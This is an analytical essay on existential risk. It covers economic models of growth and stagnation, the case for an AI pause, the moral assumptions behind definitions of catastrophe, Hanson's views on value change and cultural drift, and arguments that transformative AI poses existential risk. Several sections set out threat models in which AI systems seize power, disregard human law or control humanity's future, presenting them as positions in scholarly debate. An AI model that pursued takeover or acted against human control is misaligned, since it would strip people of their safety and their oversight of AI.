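Some economists also worry that stagnation could end in extinction. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) study the hazard rate, the chance in each period that human technology causes an existential catastrophe. In their simplest model, this rate depends only on how advanced technology is, so if progress stops while the rate is above zero, people face the same risk every year for ever.

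At a yearly risk of 0.1%, the chance of surviving for 1,000 years is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. After 5,000 years it is below 1%, and it continues to fall towards zero. In general, the chance of survival is e^(−H), where H is the hazard rate added up over the period. People can survive indefinitely only if the hazard rate falls quickly enough for H to stay finite. If the rate starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century, H is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on, or 0.2 in total. The chance of surviving indefinitely is then about 82%.

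Returning to an earlier stage of development would reduce risk only temporarily. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to the conditions of 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than today, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the rest of the century's dangers again. In their model, faster progress is safer in the long run because people spend less time at each dangerous level. If humanity must pass through a stage with a risk of 0.1% a year, its chance of survival is 82% if the stage lasts 200 years and 90% if it lasts 100.

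The simple model gives no reason to think that the hazard rate will ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer one in a second model, in which a planner can give up consumption to reduce risk. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they are willing to give up more consumption for safety. If this effect is strong enough, risk first rises with technology and later falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality rises and then falls as a country develops.

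Wealth makes people safer only if those who control dangerous technology choose to spend it on safety. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an earlier draft, one commenter objected that fear of conquest can lead countries to spend on war and dangerous technology however rich they are. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) add that people could recognise the danger too late. If developers had by then fixed the values of very powerful AI systems, those systems might underestimate the risk, and perhaps nobody would take the measures needed to reduce it.

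Trammell and Aschenbrenner also point out that their first result requires every kind of technology to speed up together. In their example, the hazard rate is the level of dangerous technology multiplied by a factor that falls as safety improves. This factor follows a fixed schedule, in proportion to 1/(1 + t)², where t is time. If dangerous technology grows in proportion to the square root of 1 + t, humanity has a chance of surviving forever. If it grows in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5, the chance is zero, because the hazard rate still falls every year but too slowly.

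Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, also focuses on the balance between danger and protection in his *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026). He argues that markets will produce too little defence, because private developers can profit from dangerous capabilities while much of the benefit of better defences goes to rivals and later generations. He reports Trammell and Aschenbrenner's finding that growth can raise or lower the risk, and does not conclude that growth is safe in itself. He says a society that doubled both its GDP and its extinction risk would have made "a much less impressive bargain than the national accounts suggest".

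Aschenbrenner stated the case for growth more boldly in *The Risks of Stagnation*, writing that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". A later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) is more cautious, concluding that if any risky technology already exists, the rate of growth that minimises risk is typically above zero.

### A pause and a permanent halt

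The argument changes if the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from living with it afterwards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss a "Russian roulette" model by the economist Charles Jones, in which each new experiment carries some chance of catastrophe. If each of ten experiments carries a 5% risk, humanity has a 60% chance of surviving all ten, whether it runs them over ten years or a thousand. If it stops for good after three, the chance is 86%. Stagnation is then safer, provided that existing technology is harmless.

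Suppose instead that current technology carries a 0.1% risk of destroying humanity each year, and that one more invention would remove that risk for ever but has a 10% chance of destroying humanity itself. Developing the invention immediately gives a 90% chance of survival. Never developing it is safer for about the first 105 years and more dangerous after that. If people wait twenty years and use the time to halve the invention's danger, their chance of survival is 0.999^20 × 0.95, or about 93%. A pause can therefore be the safest course even where permanent stagnation would eventually be fatal.

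*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on agreements to restrain AI development, makes a similar distinction. In its model, a pause stops the danger from rapid jumps in capability. The danger from existing systems continues but falls as researchers learn more about safety. The paper assumes that one year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. If safety research were much less productive, a pause would achieve less.

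The forum post *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* warns that a worldwide pause in AI research would make permanent stagnation more likely. This is a reason to ask how a pause would end, but it is a major concern only if the pause has a serious chance of lasting forever. A very good future that would last for millions of years loses little of its value if it is delayed by twenty.

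### The values in the definition

People who want humanity to survive can accept the economic argument without sharing Bostrom's hopes for the far future, but accepting his view of plateauing requires more than wanting humanity to survive. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that definitions like his depend on three moral views, and that few people hold all three.

Transhumanism is the view that it is valuable to explore ways of living beyond the present human form, including as digital minds. Total utilitarianism is the view that people should bring about the greatest total well-being, so creating more happy people makes the world better. Strong longtermism is the view that, in at least some situations, people may be obliged to choose whatever is best for the very long run.

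Each view affects how we judge the Danish world. Someone who is not a total utilitarian may not see the absence of 10^38 simulated people as a loss to anyone. Someone who doubts that digital minds can live good lives will not count most of them. Someone who gives distant generations less weight will care more about how well the Danes are living. Cremer and Kemp object that the original definition puts near-term extinction in a nuclear war in the same worst-case category as a billion years of sustainable, equitable life without major technological progress, which they think most people would find unintuitive.

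Cremer and Kemp cite two surveys as evidence that utilitarian and transhumanist views are rare. In one, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the wider family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs. In the other, 90% of 760 respondents from the World Transhumanist Association were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. The second survey dates from 2007, so it is weak evidence of who holds transhumanist views now. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view can be correct, but they object to relying on one unrepresentative view when nobody can be sure which moral theory is right, especially since scholars in the field advise governments.

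Their remedy is to separate the study of how humanity might go extinct or suffer a catastrophe from the ethical questions of whether extinction would be bad and which forms of society are good. People with different values could then use the same research, for example on nuclear war, and decide democratically which risks to accept.

A defender can reply that the version based on expected value does not assume a particular view of what is valuable. If someone values the Danish world at 90 and a spacefaring one at 100, the expected value at even odds is 95, and a permanent plateau removes only about 5% of it, so this person can use Greaves's formula and deny that plateauing is a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp argue, however, that abstract definitions can hide the moral assumptions behind them. The formula is neutral, but its users have to supply the values, and a reader who sees only the result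 may not know which values they chose.

Greaves doubts that a definition free of value judgements would be adequate, because the only one available defines existential catastrophe as premature extinction, which leaves out permanent tyranny. She suggests keeping the value judgement in the concept, then using more neutral terms to study the particular events that seem likely to fit it. This partly matches Cremer and Kemp's proposal, although Greaves would still use the value judgement to choose which events to study.

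Leigh's lecture contains evidence that concern about extinction does not require longtermist values. Jones used what people already pay to reduce their own risk of death to estimate how much they should pay to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. Leigh reports that some versions of Jones's model justify spending 1% of GDP a year even if future generations count for nothing, and that Jones's main "selfish" estimate is above 8%. But this answers the objection only for extinction, because people alive today would lose much less from a comfortable plateau than from being killed.

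Bostrom also appeals to moral uncertainty. He argues that present ideas about what is valuable may be badly mistaken, so humanity should preserve its ability to recognise value and steer towards it. A plateau that took away this ability would be a serious loss even to many people who have no wish to become digital minds. But each generation might be free to end a plateau. A billion years is about forty million generations, and only one would need to start developing technology again. A comfortable plateau would probably be permanent only if something stopped people from leaving it, such as exhausted resources or a government that nobody could remove. In that case, even people who liked their lives would have some reason to object.

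### Futures far below the best

Flawed realisation raises a separate problem, since almost any future will have flaws. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that most futures in which humanity survives fall far short of what it could have achieved. The paper compares futures with the best feasible one, which it places at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. It calls a future "near-best", or a eutopia, if that future achieves at least 90% of the best feasible future's value, and "mostly-great" if it achieves at least 50%.

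Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future they call "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live at any one time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. They argue that this world could still miss most of the value it could have achieved, without its inhabitants noticing.

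A future could fall short because society stays small. If more happy lives make the future better in proportion to their number, a galaxy full of flourishing people could be billions of times more valuable than a society confined to our solar system. The society might also treat conscious digital beings as property, or give them full voting rights and so lose whatever was distinctive about human values. It might also be wrong about what makes a life go well. If only pleasure matters, a world of friendship and achievement would use resources that could have produced far more pleasure, while a world of blissful but otherwise empty lives would lose most of its value if friendship and achievement matter for their own sake.

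Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of the future as a product of many factors. If a society scores 80% on each of ten factors, its future is worth 0.8^10, or about 11% of the best future. Averaging the factors would still give 80%, so the conclusion depends heavily on the decision to multiply. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that multiplying factors between zero and one can never produce a future worse than nothing, although such futures are easy to imagine. It also notes that with hundreds of factors, an average future might be worth only 10^-20 of a near-best one. A little over 200 factors at 80% each would give that result.

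On this percentage scale, eutopia is more than twice as good as another future if a 50–50 gamble between eutopia and near-term extinction is better than getting the other future for certain. If common-sense utopia achieves less than half the value of eutopia, one should prefer a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people would refuse that gamble. If their refusal reflects their considered values, common-sense utopia is at least mostly great by those values, and the claim that most futures fall far short is much weaker. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view is not intuitively obvious, but they think that most plausible moral theories lead to it on closer examination.

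### When a shortfall is a catastrophe

Moorhouse and MacAskill reserve the term "existential catastrophe" for futures of near-zero value, and treat surviving and flourishing as separate goals. But if a common-sense utopia is worth only a millionth of the best feasible future, it becomes hard to distinguish a disappointing future from a catastrophe. On a scale with extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, that utopia would score almost 0. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against reading such futures as barren or hollow. Our own world with all its harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible, but it would still be a very good place to live.

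If humanity's potential means the value of the best future still possible, any event that permanently kept humanity in a common-sense utopia could count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves's test is usually less demanding because it compares the outcome with what people could expect. If they could only expect a future worth 10 out of 100, getting one worth 10 is no loss.

Most futures can still count as existential catastrophes under the test when a few are enormously better than the rest. Suppose one future in a hundred is worth 1,000 and the others are worth 1. The expected value is 10.99, nearly all of which comes from the rare good future. An event that settled humanity in one of the ordinary futures would remove about 91% of this value and meet even the 90% threshold. An existential catastrophe would then be 99% likely, even though the people who lived after it might be happy. If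 the ordinary futures were worth 20, the same event would remove only 33% of the expected value.

Greaves's requirement that an event cause the loss would exclude some of these cases, since the best future might be lost without any particular event causing it. A better reason for caution is that calling all of these cases existential would put a permanent tyranny in the same class as a free and happy world that never settled another galaxy.

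The existential risk label matters most to people who use it to set priorities. Bostrom proposed a rule, called Maxipok, that people who care equally about all times should concentrate on reducing existential risk. MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against it in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They say the rule would make sense if nearly all likely futures were either extremely good or close to worthless, because avoiding catastrophe would then secure almost everything of value. They think futures vary much more than this. In *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, they add that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in during the coming century, and that people could influence which ones do.

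If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and the average future after survival is worth 10 out of 100, the expected value is 8. Removing every risk to survival would raise it to 10, while doubling the value of the future after survival would raise it to 16. This calculation leaves out how difficult each would be. A commenter on a forum post of *Against Maxipok* replies that Maxipok can be a useful rule of thumb even if it is not strictly true. People with very different values can recognise extinction as a loss and try to prevent it together, whereas they may never agree on which flourishing future to aim for.

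## Large changes in values and culture

People from different times can disagree about what makes a future good, just as people alive today do. Suppose that in 200 years everyone is healthy, prosperous and content, but hardly anyone values democracy, privacy or lifelong friendship. Those people would see nothing wrong with their world, while many people alive now would think it had lost something precious. Bostrom's term "flawed realisation" could fit such a future only if its inhabitants' own standards do not determine whether it is good.

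### Hanson's argument about fear of the future

In 2023 a petition from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for a six-month moratorium on AI research. Many people at the time feared that AI systems would develop values unlike those of humans. The economist Robin Hanson replied that people's own descendants would have unfamiliar values too. His argument has three premises:

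1. Humans are culturally malleable, as anthropologists have shown in detail.
2. Over the past 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at rates that roughly tracked technological and economic change.
3. Technological and economic change will probably become more than fifty times faster within about a century.

If all three are true, people's descendants will soon have very different values, beliefs and behaviour, even if nobody builds advanced AI. If change were fifty times faster than it is now, someone who lived to eighty would see as much of it as 4,000 years would bring at today's pace. Older people would live alongside younger people who were more powerful and disagreed with them about almost everything.

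Hanson thinks an acceleration of this size has happened before. In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, an interview for the newsletter Nothing Human, he says that the world economy once doubled about every thousand years and now doubles in under twenty. Another fiftyfold acceleration would make it double about every five months.

He then compares this future with the most dramatic fear about AI, in which a single system suddenly improves itself, takes over the world and kills everyone. He sees three main differences. In the AI scenario, people would build their heirs instead of giving birth to them, the change would be much faster, and a single AI would be less likely than a whole society to respect the property of the people it had overtaken. He doubts that it matters what the heirs are made of, and he finds the speed implausible. He therefore thinks much of the fear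 of AI is fear of the future. He worries that people who see the future clearly will vote to stop AI, then the next big change, and so on until progress ends.

The premises are weaker than they look. A loose correlation over 100,000 years does not show that culture could keep up with an economy that doubled every five months, since children would still take years to grow up and learn from adults. It is also hard to see how an economy could grow that fast if humans still did most of the work. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith remarks that a future without AI is not a very clear category. He also suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified ancient Greeks would be by present values if they had time to reflect on them.

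### Whether AI heirs would differ from human ones

Hanson accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it, meaning that they treat it as a hostile out-group. Carlsmith agrees that fear of difference has a bad history, but he points out that some differences are worth fearing, such as a neighbour's willingness to murder. He separates the worry that AI systems might kill people, overthrow governments and take property from the worry that they might fill the future with things of no value.

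A culture's values can change without anyone being killed. If AI systems killed everyone, the victims would also lose everything they hoped for, and one can judge that a catastrophe without choosing between present and future values.

Hanson replies that people obey the law mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for Quillette, he notes that working adults could try to kill all the retired people and take their wealth. He thinks one reason they don't is that whoever starts such a revolution may become the target of the next. He expects similar incentives to restrain AI systems. Carlsmith doubts that the law would keep protecting humans if AI systems held most of the hard power. The comparison with retired people also omits that workers have retired parents and expect to retire themselves, whereas an AI system will never become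 human.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay offers another defence of Hanson. Clever people could in principle band together against everyone else, but they don't see themselves as a group with common interests. AI systems might not either, which would make a takeover harder to organise. Another reader replies that humans might fare just as badly without a unified AI coalition, unless many of the systems were reliably on their side.

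Human descendants might also share more with people today than machines would. Hanson expects AI systems to think roughly like humans, because developers will design them for jobs that humans do now. But as Carlsmith says, a system can fit into the economy without having human values. Human heirs would at least inherit bodies that feel hunger and pain, and probably an attachment to their children. The later *Our Big Oops* (Hanson, 2025) supports this reply by suggesting that modern people may be reverting to a human nature that culture had partly suppressed. If such a nature exists, it limits how far human values can move, and machines need not share it.

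The speed of a change in values matters even if the final result is the same. Over five centuries, each generation can argue about the next step and reverse a mistake, but a change over twenty years leaves many people in a world whose customs they no longer understand. In the Quillette essay, Hanson proposes insurance that would pay out if AI suddenly took most jobs. That would replace lost income but would not give anyone time to adapt. By 2024 he was more worried about speed himself, and said on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 235*) that the unprecedented rate at which people change their values should frighten them.

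### Cultural drift

That interview was about a theory Hanson calls cultural drift. *My Culture Posts*, his list of his writing on culture up to February 2025, has only five posts from before 2024 and several dozen from then on. The theory starts from the view that humans owe their success mainly to copying useful behaviour from one another. Groups with helpful customs grow and others imitate them, while groups with harmful customs shrink or disappear. In this theory, a custom is maladaptive if it makes a group less able to survive and reproduce, whether or not it is morally wrong.

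Hanson says that most people in 1700 lived in hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures of about a thousand people each. Many lived close to starvation, so neighbours soon absorbed any village that adopted a damaging custom. Governments have since merged these cultures into a hundred or two national ones, and he thinks the elites of those nations now share a single culture. Wealth, health and peace let a culture survive damaging customs for much longer. The economy also changes faster than before, and activists and youth movements deliberately change customs for reasons that have little to do with survival.

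A hypothetical example shows why cultural variety matters. Suppose each of 100,000 independent cultures has a 10% chance per century of adopting a ruinous custom. After ten centuries, about 35,000 would have avoided it, and they could spread into the land of those that had failed. A single culture would have about a 35% chance of avoiding it, and no other culture could replace it if it failed.

Hanson drew a similar lesson from business on The Jim Rutt Show, arguing that industries improve mostly because good companies replace bad ones. Managers have money at stake and can fire almost anyone, yet they usually fail to repair a company's culture once it has decayed.

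He is concerned about drift in the norms that people enforce on one another, such as those about marriage, education and family size, because it is hard for anyone to test an alternative alone. He does not think that all behaviour is drifting. Individuals and firms can try out a new technology by themselves, and he thinks such innovation is faster than ever.

### Falling fertility as evidence

Hanson's main evidence is the worldwide fall in birth rates. Another of his posts, *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*, argues that healthy species do not decline in times of plenty and peace. It lists nine ways old habits may now produce fewer children. For example, contraception lets people enjoy sex without becoming parents, pensions replace children as security in old age, and the pursuit of status leads people to spend many years in education.

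Any of these could lower birth rates even in a world with 100,000 competing cultures. Falling fertility therefore supports the claim that modern customs are maladaptive, but it is much weaker evidence that a loss of variety is the cause. Hanson replies that a healthy process would correct such problems sooner. He asked five AI language models how much sooner, and their median estimate was a factor of about 5.5, meaning a correction that once took 50 years would now take 275. Nobody has measured this, so the estimates are guesses. He also mentions mental illness, drug addiction and excessive regulation as possible signs of drift, but these have many other possible causes.

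*Our Big Oops* projects that the world's population and economy will peak and then shrink, and that innovation will stop. Small religious groups with large families would eventually take over. Hanson's examples are the Amish, a Christian community wary of modern technology, and the Haredim, who are strictly Orthodox Jews. He says that both double about every twenty years, as Christians did for three centuries in the Roman Empire.

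There are about 400,000 Amish today. If their number doubled every 20 years, there would be about 410 million after two centuries and 13 billion after three. For that to happen, they would have to keep up their birth rate and keep their children in the community throughout. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a response from the Nothing Human interviewer, points out that by some counts a tenth of Americans descend from the *Mayflower* Puritans, another closed group with large families. Few of those descendants live as Puritans.

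The response also gives reasons to doubt that innovation would stop. Hanson relies on economic models in which fewer people produce fewer new ideas, but Charles Jones, whose paper he cites, says his results "are not a forecast". Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two leading scholars of cultural evolution, think formal education and research institutions have made progress less dependent on population size. Boyd says he would be more worried if the population fell to 100,000. Hanson thinks Boyd has overlooked the relevant economics. He accepts that cheap AI with human abilities could keep the economy growing, but is sceptical that it will arrive in time.

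### A recoverable decline or an endless cycle

Hanson does not expect drift to cause extinction. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a forum post about a talk he gave in 2024, quotes him as calling the outcome "not existential", though "pretty bad". He compares it to the fall of Rome. In the Nothing Human interview he says democracy, gender equality and open inquiry might disappear "at least for a long while".

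A few centuries of decline followed by recovery would not be an existential catastrophe under any of the main definitions. Such a decline would not have to involve mass death, because populations can shrink through lower birth rates alone. It could still count as a global catastrophe under Open Philanthropy's broadly worded definition if living standards stopped rising.

But Hanson also expects the Amish and Haredim to grow rich, merge into a single culture and then decline too. In October 2026 he wrote that without new ways to adapt, civilisations "may keep falling and rising indefinitely". Bostrom counts endless cycles of collapse and recovery as a form of permanent stagnation, so this outcome would be an existential catastrophe by his definition, though a single decline would not.

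A single successful civilisation would end the cycle. If each has an independent 10% chance of finding a remedy, the chance that at least one of the first twenty succeeds is 88%. The cycle Hanson predicts would be an existential catastrophe only if a remedy is almost impossible to find, or if each collapse makes the next attempt harder.

The forum post asks from whose point of view any of this is a problem. When a culture with more children replaces one with fewer, selection is working normally, and the losses Hanson lists are losses by modern liberal standards. Hanson accepted this in a comment, saying that Romans who liked their own culture had reason to prevent Christians from replacing it, and that he describes culture from the outside to show people that theirs is under threat. He uses the theory of evolution to explain why liberal culture might disappear, but he would mind because of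 his own values.

Hanson also offers a reason meant for people with other values. Anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs their lineage to survive, and maladaptive lineages die out. But survival doesn't measure how good a culture is, since people who had come through centuries of famine might be very well adapted and still lead miserable lives. In *Our Big Oops*, he even considers reviving poverty, war and disease to restore selection, though he notes the severe harm this would cause.

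### Whether Hanson's two positions are consistent

Hanson argued in 2023 that people were too afraid of heirs with different values, but a year later he was worried about losing the values of his own culture. In autumn 2026 he was still publishing against "othering" AI as well as about cultural drift, so he had not simply changed his mind.

Ivan, the interviewer at Nothing Human, asks Hanson why someone who welcomes AI descendants should care so much about cultural decline. Hanson answers that his priority is for humanity or its descendants to continue in some form. He also thinks that nobody can stop change or preserve an entire culture, but that people can choose the few things they value most and attach them to something likely to survive. He would give the same advice about AI.

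The positions are compatible if Hanson accepts changes that competition keeps in check and fears those it does not. But in his 2023 argument he expected economic change to become more than fifty times faster, while in his theory of drift he expects innovation to stop. These cannot both happen at the same time, and which one happens could depend on whether capable AI arrives first.

The Amish and Haredim in his forecast would flourish by their own standards, and he praises them as reliable people who help their neighbours. He still fears their success because they do not value open intellectual inquiry, which he values most. That fear is reasonable, but it is a fear of successors with different values, so he can't dismiss the same fear in others as mere prejudice.

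### Whose values should set the baseline

Hanson defends leaving the future alone by suggesting that people today are glad the ancient Greeks failed to make later generations more Greek. Carlsmith replies that nearly everyone is glad to have their own values. If people now created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, those beings would be glad that nobody had prevented their creation. Anyone who judged changes only by the descendants' values would therefore approve of almost any change, however terrible.

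Almost any deep moral change counts as a loss when judged by present values, including changes that turn out to be improvements. People today also disagree about values, and *Democratising Risk* objects to scholars speaking for humanity on the basis of values that few people hold.

Carlsmith instead asks what the Greeks would think on reflection. Aristotle defended slavery, but he might have changed his mind if someone had explained to him why no person is by nature another's property. In that case, he would have been making a mistake by his own lights if he had prevented its abolition. The three baselines give different results for different changes:

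| Change | Earlier people's values at the time | Later people's values | Earlier people's values after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition of slavery, as Aristotle might see it | Loss | Gain | Gain, if argument would persuade him |
| Heirs who want as much suffering as possible | Loss | Gain | Loss |
| A devout and illiberal culture replaces a liberal one | Loss | Gain | Uncertain |

The choice can also affect whether a change counts as an existential catastrophe under Greaves's test. Suppose extinction is worth 0, people today value the future they expect at 100, and they would value a future with very different customs at 30. A change that led to the second future would remove 70% of the value, which exceeds a threshold of 50%. If reflection would lead them to value the same future at 80, the loss would be only 20%.

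Reflection is only a partial answer, because people who start from different values may still disagree after thinking carefully. Hanson also argues that reasoning had little to do with past changes in values, which he attributes to competition, accident and economic change. Carlsmith argues that if the Greeks would have been horrified by the present even after full reflection, and people today should follow their example by not interfering, then people today should expect to be horrified by the future too. Hanson would need to explain why that is good.

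It may be easier to judge how values change than to predict where they will end up. People with different values could agree to accept changes that come from open debate, in communities that members are free to leave, and to reject changes that come from indoctrination or from killing dissenters. By this standard, AI could do harm if it eroded human influence over culture, even if everyone ended up content. The standard is not neutral, though, because it would be unacceptable to a community that regards open debate as corrupting.

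### Successors to *Homo sapiens*

Like Bostrom, Greaves does not think that humanity's evolution into another species would in itself be a catastrophe. She adds that artificial intelligence or even a rival species could replace *Homo sapiens* without catastrophe "from the impartial point of view", provided the successors have the intelligence and sentience (the capacity for well-being) that make humans special. In a footnote she allows that a non-sentient AI might also replace humanity without an existential catastrophe, if it created large numbers of other beings with very good lives.

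Successors could meet this condition without sharing anyone's present opinions, because it concerns what they are like and how well they live. Someone with a special loyalty to humanity could reject it, as could someone who cares what successors do with their lives. A standard example in discussions of AI is a machine that wants only to fill the universe with paperclips. If many such machines were intelligent and enjoyed the work, a person who values only happiness might call that future a success, but most other people would call it a waste.

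Carlsmith's essay belongs to a series, *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, about how agents with different values should treat one another. The series opens with a very short argument for AI risk, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and that this is frightening. Carlsmith admits that the logic is far from airtight. Greaves's condition helps to show what is missing, since greater power alone does not show that the new species would kill anyone or lead worse lives. The dispute is not mainly about whether minds can be made of silicon, since Carlsmith reports that the people who fear AI most, such as the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, are generally willing to care about the welfare of machines that can feel.

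Her condition also does not specify how the replacement happens. If machines killed eight billion people and the machines' descendants then lived very good lives for a billion years, the killing would be a global catastrophe by every threshold based on deaths, but it might not be an existential one. If people freely chose to have fewer children and created happy digital successors, the replacement might be neither.

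### Control over future values

If people today would still consider the future worthless after reflection were change left unguided, they have a reason to steer it. Carlsmith accepts this conclusion but remains uneasy about it. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that would create Sally, who cares only about paperclips. Someone diverts it towards another button, which creates Bill, who lives by moral rules. This does not brainwash Sally, because she never exists. Carlsmith adds that training an AI raises more serious worries about brainwashing than pressing a button does, because it does not look like creating a mind from scratch. He also thinks people could steer the future without fixing today's opinions in place, as long as they left room for moral progress they would endorse.

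Controlling how values change across the whole world would take enormous power. In the Quillette essay, Hanson says it may be worth considering central powers that would allow only widely approved changes. Such an authority could become the kind of world government that Caplan warns about, and if it lasted, it could lock in its founders' mistakes. Hanson's later theory gives another reason for caution, because a single authority would leave the world with even less cultural variety. If it chose a harmful norm, there might be no other culture left as an example of a different way to live.

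## Transformative AI and the argument from large impacts

Writers often compare the arrival of advanced AI to the spread of farming and industry, and many of them also call advanced AI an existential risk. Some infer the risk from the comparison, reasoning that such a large change must endanger humanity's future. That inference needs further premises, and most of the disagreement is about those premises.

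### Defining AI by the size of its effects

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that Open Philanthropy used "transformative AI" to mean, roughly, AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He judged a development's importance by how many people it would affect and how deeply, which leaves open whether it would help or harm them. He did not discuss the risks of AI in the post.

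Because this definition leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed one. AI is transformative if it meets any of these conditions:

- it could do, without help, all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition
- it could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or earned over half the world's wages, for about what it would cost to employ people
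- it is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as a technology for surveillance or weapons.

An AI system that helped scientists end most disease could qualify as transformative, and so could one that kept a police state in power. The condition about jobs concerns what AI can do, whether or not anyone has lost work to it. *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk* quotes a similar definition from the research group Epoch, covering AI that would cause a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution "if deployed widely". AI could therefore be transformative before it had changed most people's lives.

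*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that the meaning of "comparable to the industrial revolution" is far from obvious. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, tried to clarify the comparison by charting six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the Industrial Revolution was much larger on these measures than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

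Muehlhauser wanted to show how large a change his colleagues had in mind, but his charts also show why size is a poor measure of catastrophe. In them, the Industrial Revolution is a larger change than the Black Death, though it was not a worse catastrophe.

*Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk* quotes another definition, which requires "practically irreversible change" that affects most important aspects of life. This adds permanence, but an existential catastrophe requires a permanent loss, not just a permanent change. The spread of literacy, for example, is probably irreversible, but few people consider it a loss.

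### From large impacts to existential risk

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) sets out the inference step by step. AI Impacts is a research project on the future of AI, and "x-risk" is short for existential risk. In paraphrase, the argument runs:

1. Advanced AI will probably have a large impact on the world compared with other developments.
2. It is therefore more likely than they are to affect humanity's long-term course.
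3. Other things being equal, developments with a large impact on the future are more likely to be worth influencing.
4. Some developments are easier to influence than others, but AI currently looks possible to influence.
5. Advanced AI is therefore especially likely to be worth trying to influence.

AI Impacts presents this argument as support for the claim that AI poses an existential risk, but its conclusion is not about risk. Suppose the future is worth 100 now, and AI will certainly raise its value to either 300 or 400. Influencing AI could then be extremely worthwhile even though AI posed no danger.

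A shorter version of the argument, from 2024, deals with risk directly. Its premises are that AI will have very large impacts relative to the scale of human society and that large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks.

A simple model shows when the second premise holds. Suppose the future has a value of 100, a change shifts that value by an amount drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and a loss of more than 50 counts as a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is about one in 3.5 million if the standard deviation is 10, and 16% if it is 50. But if the larger change also brings an average gain of 100, the chance falls to about one in 740. A wider spread of outcomes therefore raises the risk if the average effect stays the same, though a large change may well be good or bad on average.

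The economist Tyler Cowen reasons similarly about one part of the transition. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) predicted that people who excel at working with AI will displace much of the professional class that now runs business and politics in cities such as London. He thinks people should be "broadly agnostic" about any change that big, and that anyone who is agnostic should be worried because things are fairly good at present.

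This argument makes sense if the present is better than most of the alternatives and nobody can tell which alternative will follow. It is weaker if people can steer the change, or at least reject the parts they dislike. Cowen himself thinks powerful AI is more likely to be good than bad overall.

### Objections to the argument

AI Impacts lists six counterarguments to the 2021 version. The first is that the argument is a rule of thumb and not strictly true. Another is that "advanced AI" bundles together many systems and uses, and any large enough bundle has a large impact. Modern science could also count as a single development, as could the survival of global agriculture for another year. The same objection applies to the 2024 version. If the world stopped producing electricity, the effects would be enormous, but people don't call electricity companies an existential risk for that reason.

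The right baseline for measuring AI's impact is also unclear. It could be a world that never develops AI or a world that stays as it is today, but AI Impacts considers both highly unlikely. Someone deciding how to influence AI needs to compare realistic ways its development might go.

Even with a suitable baseline, the rule works better for dismissing trivial problems than for ranking serious ones. It shows that nobody should spend half an hour choosing a flavour of jam, but it is little help in deciding whether to work on AI or on improving institutions, since both are important and one person can make only a tiny difference to either.

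A further objection to the 2024 version is that trivial acts can also have vast consequences, so the same reasoning might imply that nobody should ever leave the house. Greaves's use of expected value deals with this case and the similar one of helping a stranger across the road, since nobody has evidence that leaving the house is worse than staying at home. The objection therefore has little force where people have evidence about the effects of a change.

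The researcher Richard Ngo, whose 2019 blog post gave the argument its name, distinguished a weak version from a strong one. In the weak version, AI will be at least as big an economic jump as the Industrial Revolution and will therefore affect the long-term future. In the strong version, AI will make humans the second most intelligent species on Earth. Humans largely control the world because of their intelligence, so machines that are much more intelligent will probably control humanity's future unless people find a reliable way to prevent it. Ngo wrote that nobody had yet found one.

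AI Impacts rightly treats the strong version as a separate argument, because it depends much more on who would hold power after the change than on the size of the change. It also faces separate objections. Human dominance may owe more to shared knowledge and cooperation than to individual intelligence, and powerful countries have often ruled weaker ones without wiping them out. But a weaker people can lose a great deal even if some of its members survive, as happened in the Americas.

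### Stakes and leverage

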